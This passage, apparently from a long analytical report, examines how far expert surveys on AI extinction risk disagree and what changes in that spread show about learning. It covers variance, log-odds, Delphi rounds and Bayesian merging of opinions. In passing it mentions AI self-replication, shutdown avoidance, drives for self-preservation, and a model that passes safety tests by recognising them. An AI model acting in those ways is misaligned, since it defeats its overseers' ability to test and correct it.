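The averages don't show a trend either. The summit's 25% is slightly below Bensinger's median of 30%, which would suggest a small fall. But Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also asked about the next 50 years, a period closer to the summit's deadline, and got a median of 5%, which would suggest a fivefold rise. Neither comparison with 2026 can be trusted, because two surveys of overlapping organisations, published in the same year, differed by a factor of three.

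The summit's attendees may also be unrepresentative of specialists. In the online discussion of the results, a critic said that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by leading members of that circle, and then polled them. The critic guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. One organiser accepted that the group was selected, but thought that many attendees had answered before reading the memos. If the critic is right, the summit's figures understate how much specialists as a whole disagree.

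Some attendees also interpreted the question differently from one another. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another did not count a loss of human control as disempowerment as long as humans' considered preferences still shaped the future. Two people with the same expectations for 2100 could therefore have given very different numbers.

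Differences in when attendees expected artificial general intelligence explain little of their disagreement about risk. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected dates account for about 6% of the variance in the estimates (the correlation squared). Most attendees expected the technology before 2036, and they still disagreed about whether humanity would survive it and stay in control.

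### Between communities or inside them

The variance of two combined groups is the sum of two parts. The within-group part is the average of the two groups' variances. The between-group part is the variance that would remain if everyone gave their group's mean.

The summit attendees can represent specialists. Their mean answer was 34.1%, with a standard deviation of 24.2 points. The best match for researchers in general is the basic version of AI Impacts' 2023 extinction question, because Grace and colleagues report both the mean (16.2%) and the standard deviation (23 points).

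If both groups count equally, the combined mean is 25.15%. Each group's mean is 8.95 points from it, which gives a between-group variance of 80 (8.95 squared). The variances within the groups are 586 and 529, which average 557. Of the total variance of 637, 13% comes from the difference between the groups and 87% from disagreement within them.

| Weight given to each group | Variance between | Variance within | Share between |
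|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80 | 557 | 13% |
| By number of respondents (59 and 1,321) | 13 | 531 | 2% |

Weighting the two groups equally gives about the highest share that any weighting of these figures can produce. If every researcher's answer rose, or every specialist's fell, by enough to make the two means match, the combined standard deviation would drop only from 25.2 to 23.6 points.

The two questions differ in their deadlines and in the causes they cover, so the 18-point gap is an imprecise measure of how far the communities' views differ. The conclusion does not depend on its exact size. With the 2024 mean of 18.3% that Portfolio reports, and the same standard deviation, the share of variance that lies between the groups falls to 10%. Even if specialists averaged 50%, with their spread unchanged, that share would be only about a third.

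The communities look further apart in log-odds. The middle half of the specialists' answers at the summit runs from 14% to 50%, while the middle half of the 2023 researchers' answers probably runs from 1% to 20%. The specialists' range is almost twice as wide in percentage points (36 against 19) but much narrower in log-odds (1.8 against 3.2). Few specialists think the risk is tiny, whereas general researchers' views of it range from negligible to large. A rough estimate, which assumes that answers in both groups follow a bell curve in log-odds, puts just under a fifth of the variance between the groups and the rest within them.

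Differences can be larger between individual research groups than between broader communities. In Bensinger's survey, the five MIRI researchers averaged 80% on the second question and the OpenAI respondents averaged 21%. That 59-point gap is more than three times the one between summit attendees and machine-learning authors. Some research groups therefore have a distinctive view, but "safety specialists" is too broad a category to have one.

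Severin Field's survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* allows a similar test because it asked everyone the same questions. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. The safety researchers came mainly from a fellowship programme in Cambridge. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

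The groups differed most on the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The mean rating was 1.6 among safety researchers, 3.3 among academics and 3.6 in industry. These differences account for only about a fifth of the variance in ratings, based on the groups' shares of the sample and an overall standard deviation of 1.19. Group differences account for about 1% of the variance on whether advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. The safety researchers' averages are all consistent with a group of seven people, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

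Field attributes the disagreement to two clusters of beliefs. In the "controllable tool" view, AI is software without goals of its own, people can switch it off if it misbehaves, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AI will develop its own drives, and researchers should take precautions. Respondents with the first view tended to know less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the term, which refers to the prediction that AI systems with many different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

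The clusters show which beliefs tend to go together, but they do not divide respondents into two camps. Field links two beliefs when their correlation is at least 0.25, which is weak enough for many people to hold one without the other. Opinion that varied smoothly from one extreme to the other would produce the same pattern. At least 20% of respondents also mixed the two views, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated.

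Unfamiliarity with the arguments might cause the lack of concern, as Field suspects, or worry might lead people to read safety research.

### Polls of wider groups

*Forecasting AI Progress*, from late 2019, reported a median of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome. This figure is more likely to reflect the survey's less demanding definition of human-level machine intelligence than a dip in concern between the AI Impacts rounds of 2016 and 2022, since respondents may have been picturing a weaker technology. Their other answers give no sign of an unusual sample. They put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2060, while Portfolio gives 2061 for the 2016 survey and 2059 for 2022.

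Svenska Dagbladet's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, published in November 2026, found extreme disagreement. According to Omni, the most pessimistic were three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, who put the risk at 60–80% by 2050. Others called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group said nobody knows enough to make an estimate.

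That third group can't be included in a standard deviation or an interquartile range. A researcher who refuses to give a number may be as unsure as one who answers 50%, but only the 50% answer affects the results. In a survey that requires a probability, a researcher who doesn't want to give one has to quit or invent it. An advantage of this poll is that a newspaper can report a refusal as an answer, but the respondents are too few and too selected to represent Nordic researchers.

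Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French news report, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. In December 2024, AI Impacts found that 51% of its respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment. The Cybernews survey's margin of error is about 10 points either way because of its sample size, so the two results are compatible. However, Alliancy's report does not define the catastrophe, which could be much less severe than extinction.

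Cybernews also asked about AI's long-term effect on humanity. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the survey, reports that 48.5% expected a very good or fairly good effect, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. Each respondent chose a single outcome, so the 9.7% is a share of people and isn't comparable with AI Impacts' mean of 9% for "extremely bad", which is an average of probabilities.

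*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), a news report of 7 November, is probably based on the same survey. Sandle writes that more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which is consistent with Playtech's figures of 39.2% for slowing it and 15.7% for suspending it, a total of 54.9%.

Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, what worried them most about AI, and did not ask for probabilities. Responsible AI UK's article on the results, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the question in its title with "our survey suggests not". This does not contradict the AI Impacts results, because an open question shows what people think of first, not how likely they think extinction is or how much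 their estimates differ.

### Why public statements cannot measure spread

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shapshak, 2026, *AI safety warnings finally heard*).

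Hubinger's figure is a lower bound, consistent with a belief of 11% or 60%, so an analyst who enters it as 10% is recording an estimate Hubinger did not give. News reports can distort such figures further. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributes the estimate to Anthropic researchers in the plural and changes the deadline to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. The article itself reports Hubinger's statement correctly.

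Later statements may also repeat earlier ones. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that week that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He confirmed the wording when the interviewer asked, and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Hubinger had used the same figure and time limit. If Hinton was reacting to a number already in the news, the match is weak evidence of how closely two independent estimates would agree.

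Experts' estimates can cover different periods even when journalists ask them the same question. *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ημέρα, summarises estimates that Business Insider requested from six safety experts. Roman Yampolskiy gave 99.9% for extinction within a century. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, gave more than 50%, possibly within five years. Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR.AI, gave 15% for catastrophe or extinction in the coming decades and 5% for the next few years. Gleave's distance from the others therefore changes by 10 points depending on which of his two answers an analyst uses.

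The greatest obstacle is that people choose whether to speak. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how Coxon's post prompted others at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to voice their fears. A colleague who put the risk at 0.1% had less reason to join in, and the number of such colleagues is unknown. A collection of these statements would therefore overstate the average estimate of the risk and could hide most of the disagreement inside the laboratories.

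The bias may sometimes run the other way. Bensinger suspected in 2021 that pessimists kept quiet in public because a high estimate makes a person sound like a crank, and Coxon claims that executives still soften their language for the press. If voicing alarm becomes more acceptable, public estimates will rise even if nobody changes their mind.

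## Studies that question the same people before and after new information

When the same people answer a question twice, the variance of their second answers equals the variance of their first answers, plus the variance of the individual changes, plus twice the covariance between first answers and changes. Because the variance of the changes can only add to the spread, a group converges only if people who started low rise relative to people who started high by enough to outweigh it.

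### Eight weeks of debate

Experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely at the end of the 2022 tournament, so the organisers ran a smaller project to find out why. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to identify the sources of their disagreement and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

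The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants because they disagreed strongly. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

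They forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than 1 million people alive or annual world output below $1 trillion.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group's median | 25% | 20% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
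| Gap in log-odds | 5.8 | 5.3 |

The gap narrowed by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end. These figures compare the two groups' medians, so they don't show whether people within each group moved closer together. They also don't measure how far apart experts in general are, because the institute picked people from opposite ends of the range of opinion.

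Nearly all the narrowing came from the concerned group, and the debate may not have caused it. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Some of the fall could also be regression to the mean. If people's estimates vary a little from week to week, people selected for giving a high number will tend to give a lower one next time. A comparison group that forecast twice without debating would have helped separate these effects.

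Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap. The institute found deeper differences in outlook. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

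### What the participants expected to change their minds

The project's main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift people's views about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average, or by about 5%.

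That average combines larger movements in opposite directions. The institute gives the example of a concerned participant who starts at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 25%. People with consistent beliefs cannot expect to become less worried, because that expectation would already be a reason to worry less. Two such people can expect a crux to bring them closer together only if they disagree about what the answer will be.

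The concerned group's median fell by 5 points in eight weeks, about four times the narrowing expected by 2030 from the answer to the METR question. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an actual change and the second is an average over possible changes. Still, it suggests that events nobody had listed as cruxes can matter more than the listed ones.

The two groups also found different questions informative. The concerned participants' best cruxes tended to be about research on giving AI the right goals, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A discovery that reassured one group might therefore not reassure the other. Questions about economic effects, which people often bring up in this debate, were poor cruxes for both groups.

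Changing the question narrowed the gap far more than the debate did. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low human well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

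### One evening at Harvard

The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* heard mainly one speaker for about an hour, while participants in the adversarial collaboration heard from both sides for weeks. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares also wrote the study.

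About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 chose the same range again. Some of the 54 may still have changed their minds, because a move from 41% to 59% would not show up.

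The paper gives no standard deviation for either survey, so the change in spread is uncertain. People's first answers did not significantly predict who would change their answers, so there is no sign that those who started low were moving closer to the rest. The next table shows that the changes depended more on how much people already knew about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

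| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates before the event, but afterwards people who knew more gave lower estimates. If all four groups had started at the same average, the event would have opened a gap of 16 points between the experts and the people who knew a little. The same hour of argument can therefore push groups apart, although the effect on the whole audience was small. Differences of this size between the groups would raise an overall standard deviation of 28 points to only about 28.5.

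Even this pattern is uncertain. Only two of the ten experts changed their answer, and the experts reported their familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard several new arguments might have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have before the event.

The event also raised the share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate from 17% to 28%, and those who raised their estimate of the risk tended to gain confidence. The paper takes this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. They may well have, but a persuasive speaker could also have this effect with a bad argument.

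People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, so the results cannot be generalised to AI researchers or to the public. Half the audience did not complete both surveys. Those who did may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. Nobody surveyed them again weeks later to see whether the change had lasted.

### Three rounds of the Delphi study

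*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the MIT study, whose 272 experts came from 37 countries. In September 2025 the experts rated AI risks and could explain their ratings. In October they saw histograms of the group's answers and each other's anonymous comments, and could revise their ratings. In November they did the same with the October results.

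The experts each rated up to 24 risks within their expertise, dividing 100% probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally severe, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two experts who gave the same probability of catastrophe could therefore have had very different events in mind.

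On average, the experts gave a 21.5% probability (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities if companies and governments took no additional measures. The interval implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. At most 120 experts rated this risk, and perhaps only about 95 if the usual proportion dropped out, so the standard deviation of their estimates was roughly 24 to 27 points. The same calculation gives 26 to 29 points for weapons and cyberattacks.

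The experts therefore still disagreed widely after the Delphi process, in which they saw one another's answers. Their spread was at least as large as the 23 percentage points among the researchers who answered AI Impacts' basic extinction question in 2023, but the questions are too different for this to show which group disagreed more.

Whether it reduced disagreement is unclear, because Saeri and colleagues do not report the spread of the severity answers in each round. They tested for consensus only on which groups are vulnerable to each risk and which are responsible for addressing it. They defined consensus as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The experts often reached it when they considered a group extremely vulnerable. Most experts expected "substantial" harm but disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

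The study's data are public. If they include the answers from earlier rounds, a comparison of rounds would be valuable. It should cover only the 214 people who completed all three rounds, because if the 58 who left had held unusually high or low views, their departure alone would have reduced the spread. The survey also pre-filled each expert's previous answers, which saved time but made it easier to leave them unchanged. This could have hidden some changes of mind.

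### Conformity or learning

Even if the answers did move closer together, the experts may not have learned anything about AI. Some may have misread a definition in the first round and corrected their answer later. Saeri and colleagues rightly count such corrections as an advantage of the method, but correcting a misreading removes a disagreement about the question rather than about the risk.

Other experts may have changed their estimates because they saw that they were far from the rest. Suppose again that five people put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, and that each moves halfway towards the average of 17.2% after seeing it.

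| | First answers | After moving halfway to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Individual estimates | 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% | 8.7%, 9.1%, 11.1%, 18.6%, 38.6% |
| Average | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Standard deviation | 22.6 points | 11.3 points |
| Standard deviation of log-odds | 2.53 | 0.71 |

The spread of answers has halved in percentage points and shrunk by almost three quarters in log-odds, although nobody has received new evidence about AI. The average is exactly as far from the truth as before. An outsider who saw only the second set of answers might trust the average more because five people roughly agree on it, but they agree because they moved toward it.

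Moving towards other people's answers can be reasonable, because their estimates are evidence if they know things you don't. In the example, an individual who moves does get closer to the truth on average. The Forecasting Research Institute distinguishes between normative influence, where people defer to their peers to fit in, and informational influence, where they assume their peers have learned something. In its adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks informational influence is the more likely reason this question was informative, but it has not separated the two.

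Informational influence can also go wrong. If ten researchers each change their estimate because a respected colleague did, the field has eleven matching answers based on one person's reasons, and all eleven are wrong if that person was mistaken.

Some written comments in the Delphi study suggest that arguments persuaded people. One expert wrote that others' input had clarified where a harm arises, and rated the companies that deploy AI as primarily responsible. Another suspected that their rating was out of line with the consensus but wrote "I stand by my rating". These comments concern responsibility and vulnerability, and Saeri and colleagues selected them as examples, so they don't show how often experts gave in to the majority on the probability of catastrophe.

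Experts in the Delphi study saw both the histograms and the written arguments, so its results don't separate the two effects. An experiment could do so by showing a random half of the experts only the histograms and the other half only the arguments. If the histograms alone brought answers together just as much, the arguments would have contributed little.

### Accuracy on questions with known answers

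Checking whether people's forecasts come true is a better test of learning, but the questions about extinction are almost useless for this in the short run. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 0.02%. Both groups thought survival almost certain, so if humanity is still here in 2030, the superforecasters will have given that outcome only 1.0002 times the probability that the experts did.

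The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that already had outcomes and found no meaningful relationship between the experts' accuracy and their long-run estimates of risk. This evidence therefore gives no grounds for dismissing either the high or the low estimates because of a poor track record.

The test was fairly weak. Its 38 questions ranged from nuclear weapons to carbon capture, and skill at forecasting solar power may have little to do with judging whether an AI system would turn against people. A test with more questions about AI could still find a relationship. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would show whether machine-learning researchers, superforecasters or prediction markets best anticipate progress. It adds that nobody has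 yet worked out how to extend such track records to long-range questions.

Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions will have answers in 2030, which will show whether the sceptics or the concerned participants had the better picture of AI in the near term. The institute leaves open how far the more accurate group should then be trusted about 2100. The participants' forecasts suggest that the answer to even one of the best questions will close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Several answers together might close more, but the institute cannot say how much because it did not measure how the questions are correlated.

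## What a change in spread can show about learning

The questions that have resolved since the 2022 tournament give no reason to prefer either high or low estimates of extinction. Agreement among AI researchers is a poor substitute for checking estimates against outcomes, because their answers can move closer together without the field learning anything. A field learns when evidence changes its members' beliefs and brings them closer to the truth, and their answers may spread out as that happens.

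### Shared evidence and wider gaps

Suppose three researchers put the risk of extinction at 1%, 5% and 20%. They then hear of a discovery that all three consider twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in any other, so each should double their odds. The first researcher's odds of 1 to 99 become 2 to 99, a probability of 2/101, or 2.0%.

| What the three researchers do | Their answers | Gap between highest and lowest | Same gap in log-odds |
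|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their answers | 1%, 5%, 20% | 19 points | 3.2 |
| Double their odds | 2.0%, 9.5%, 33.3% | 31 points | 3.2 |
| Halve their odds | 0.5%, 2.6%, 11.1% | 11 points | 3.2 |
| Adopt the middle answer | 5%, 5%, 5% | 0 points | 0 |

Alarming evidence widens the gap by 12 percentage points, even though the three agree about what the evidence means. Reassuring evidence of the same strength narrows it by 8 points. The gap in log-odds stays the same in both cases because doubling or halving the odds shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. Only the researchers who copy the middle answer reach agreement, and they do so without learning anything about AI.

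Among high answers, however, doubling the odds narrows the gap. Answers of 50% and 95% become 66.7% and 97.4%, which cuts the gap from 45 points to 31. But most answers about extinction are low, so their spread in percentage points tends to rise and fall with their average. The narrower spread of the overall-impact answers in 2023, when the mean also fell, is therefore not a sign that researchers had settled any of their differences.

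The same reasoning applies to the apparent widening in 2024. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for that year, compared with probably 1%, 5% and 20% for the basic extinction question in 2023. If everyone's odds had doubled, the median would have doubled too, but the other results don't fit that explanation. In the invented sample of 100 people that matches the 2023 answers, doubling everyone's odds raises the mean from 16.2% to 22.9%, whereas the real mean rose only to 18.3%.

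A much smaller shared change fits better. If everyone's odds rose by a quarter, the invented sample's mean would rise to 18.2% and its quartiles would become 1.2%, 6.2% and 23.8%. People who prefer round numbers would enter 23.8% as 25%, and most would probably still enter 6.2% as 5%, but the median would double if only five people in a hundred switched to 10%. The standard deviation would grow from 22.1 to 23.6 points, even though the spread of the underlying beliefs in log-odds would not change.

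The middle half of the answers covered 5 more points, but this could have happened without disagreement growing. Researchers may have reacted to shared evidence in 2024, though a change in who replied could produce similar figures.

### Disagreement as a share of total uncertainty

For a yes-or-no event with probability p, statisticians measure uncertainty by the variance, p(1−p), which is at most 0.25. An outsider who adopts a group's average answer, p̄, has an uncertainty of p̄(1−p̄). This equals the average uncertainty of the group's members plus their disagreement, measured as the variance of their answers.

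The average of pᵢ(1−pᵢ) across the group equals p̄ minus the average of pᵢ². The variance of the answers equals the average of pᵢ² minus p̄². When the two are added, the average of pᵢ² cancels and p̄ − p̄² remains, so:

p̄(1−p̄) = average of pᵢ(1−pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The next table applies this to the means and standard deviations that Grace and colleagues report for the direct extinction question.

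| Version and round | Total uncertainty | Part due to disagreement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 2022 | 0.132 | 0.049 | 37% |
| Basic, 2023 | 0.136 | 0.053 | 39% |
| Loss of control, 2022 | 0.163 | 0.069 | 42% |
| Loss of control, 2023 | 0.156 | 0.068 | 43% |
| 100 years, 2023 | 0.123 | 0.049 | 40% |

Roughly three fifths of the uncertainty is within individual researchers, who mostly give probabilities well away from 0% and 100%. The rise from 37% to 39% on the basic version of the question means little, because only 149 people answered it in 2022.

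Portfolio reports a 2024 mean of 18.3%, which gives a total of 0.150. That is higher than in 2023 because the mean moved closer to 50%. Disagreement made up 35% of the total if the standard deviation was still 23 points, and 42% if it was 25 points, so its share could have risen or fallen since 2023.

The split also shows that agreement alone need not reduce total uncertainty. If all the 2023 respondents had settled on their average of 16.2%, they would no longer have disagreed, but the total would have stayed at 0.136, and an outsider relying on the average would have been as unsure as before. The average researcher's own uncertainty would have risen 64%, from 0.083 to 0.136, because many people would have given up confident low answers.

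### How much a rational forecaster should move

A fall in individual uncertainty is closer to what people mean by learning, since evidence should make a person surer on average. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this idea into a test. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, p. If the person always updates by Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1−p).

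The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a person moves from p to q. The squared change minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q−p)² − [p(1−p) − q(1−q)] = (2p−1)(p−q)

Before the evidence arrives, a Bayesian's expected value of q is p, as with the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration. The expected value of the right-hand side is therefore zero, at this step and at every later one.

The equality holds only on average, and a single step can look like the opposite of learning. When someone moves from 5% to 10%, the squared change is 0.0025, but p(1−p) rises from 0.0475 to 0.09, so the person has become less sure. Someone at 5% who might hear news that bad must also allow for good news. Suppose the good news would lower the estimate to 2.5%. The bad news must then have a one-in-three chance for the two possible estimates to average 5%. The expected squared change is 0.00125, and the expected value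 of p(1−p) falls by the same amount, from 0.0475 to 0.04625.

A researcher who goes from 5% to 10% may therefore be updating correctly. The test can detect faulty updating only in a long record, such as one in which someone keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain. For someone who starts at 50%, initial uncertainty is 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin show that a Bayesian's total movement then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 5, because a greater chance would push expected movement above 0.25. A more careful proof lowers the threshold to 2.69.

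The simpler argument gives a threshold of 0.95 for someone who starts at 5%. That person would have to change their estimate by 5 points about 380 times before an observer could reject the idea that they were rational.

Researchers can pool the records of many people, but Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the pooled test only when total movement is at least 3. Reaching that total takes 1,200 changes of 5 percentage points, which a panel of 100 people could produce in 12 intervals if everyone moved every time. Even a record that long would be weak evidence if it covered a single question, because the panel members would all be reacting to much the same news. One alarming year could push nearly all of them towards 50%, and their movement would look excessive even though each had responded sensibly. Following many unrelated questions is a better way to build a long record.

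Augenblick and Rabin had such data, with forecasts from over three thousand people on nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' beliefs moved about 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a national survey of wage expectations and found a much larger excess, with average movement at 518% of the average reduction in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain an excess this large.

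Too much movement can come from overreacting to new evidence or from giving too little weight to earlier beliefs. Too little movement can come from underreaction or from strong enough confirmation bias. For extinction estimates, rounding could be mistaken for overreaction. A person whose belief wavers slightly around 7.5% may enter 5% one month and 10% the next, and each such switch adds 0.0025 to movement. Augenblick and Rabin find that modest rounding hardly matters but very large errors bias the result upwards.

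The test cannot show that a single person who barely changes their estimate is reasoning badly, because a Bayesian who has seen little informative evidence may also barely change theirs. It therefore cannot show that participants in the 2022 tournament were stubborn, even though most of them ended four months of debate where they started. It also cannot be applied to the AI Impacts surveys, because their published results do not follow individuals.

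### When evidence should bring people together

The classic mathematical reason to expect agreement is a theorem from David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 paper *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*. It concerns two people who start with different probabilities for an endless sequence of observations, see the same observations, and update by Bayes' rule. If their starting beliefs meet one condition, their forecasts of all future observations eventually become almost identical.

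The condition is absolute continuity, which QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* states for two sets of starting beliefs, P and Q. If every event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q, a person who believes Q is certain that the two sets of forecasts will merge. If the condition holds in both directions, both people are certain. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe this as requiring the two people to agree on which events are possible.

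This requirement is stronger than it sounds because it covers infinite sequences as well as finite ones. Suppose one engineer is certain that a system fails in exactly 1% of trials, independently each time, and another is certain that it fails in 2%. Any finite record of failures is possible on both views. But over an infinite number of trials, the first engineer is certain that the failure rate will be 1%, which the second considers impossible. Each will keep predicting their original rate, however many trials they watch. If both had given some probability to every rate between 0% and 100%, they would have converged.

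AI researchers' situation is very different from the one in the theorem, because they do not all read the same evidence and have limited time to read it. The theorem also gives no rate at which forecasts merge. It concerns forecasts of further observations, so people's forecasts can merge while they still disagree about what the observations mean.

*Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), by Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz, shows that such disagreement can persist even after people see infinitely many signals. Earlier results had assumed that people know how likely each signal is under each hypothesis. If they are even slightly unsure of this, their beliefs about the hypothesis can remain far apart.

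Suppose two researchers read an endless series of safety tests, of which 30% find that a model misbehaved. They will eventually agree that the next test has a 30% chance of finding misbehaviour. One thinks 30% is what testers would find if the models were dangerous. The other thinks testers would find the same rate with harmless models, because they work hard to provoke failures. More tests of the same kind will never settle their disagreement, since both researchers predict the same results.

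Even a small amount of shared evidence can push rational people further apart. Nielsen and Stewart prove in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that this happens exactly when the person with the lower estimate considers the evidence more likely if the event will not occur, and the person with the higher estimate considers it more likely if the event will occur.

Two researchers could respond in opposite ways to a new model that passes every safety test. One, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, is reassured and halves their odds, lowering their estimate to 2.6%. The other, at 20%, suspects that the model has learned to recognise tests and multiplies their odds by 1.5, raising their estimate to 27.3%. The gap between them grows from 15 percentage points to 25, and from 1.6 to 2.7 in log-odds. Evidence that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor can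 widen the gap in percentage points but not in log-odds. A wider gap in log-odds is therefore a better sign that people are interpreting evidence differently, or seeing different evidence.

The adversarial collaboration of 2023 found that sceptics and concerned participants considered different questions informative. An observer can't tell from a growing gap between two researchers which of them is closer to the truth, or whether either has reasoned badly.

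Agreement on a number can hide disagreement of this kind. In another example from Nielsen and Stewart, one person gives an unknown event a 10% chance and another gives it 90%. Both give a 50% chance that the event will "match" a fair coin toss, meaning that the coin lands heads and the event occurs, or that it lands tails and the event does not. Once they learn that the coin landed heads, their probabilities of a match become 10% and 90%. Two researchers who both put extinction at 10% could likewise hold opposite views about what would cause it, and the next piece of news could move their estimates apart.

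### Agreement on a wrong answer

New technical information can also make scientific beliefs move over time away from what later turns out to be the right answer. Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster named this *Negative Learning* in a 2008 paper of that title. One of their examples is the ozone layer. In the early 1980s, scientists lowered their estimates of future ozone loss because they had learned more about atmospheric chemistry. In 1985, researchers reported the hole over Antarctica, which was caused by reactions that the models had left out.

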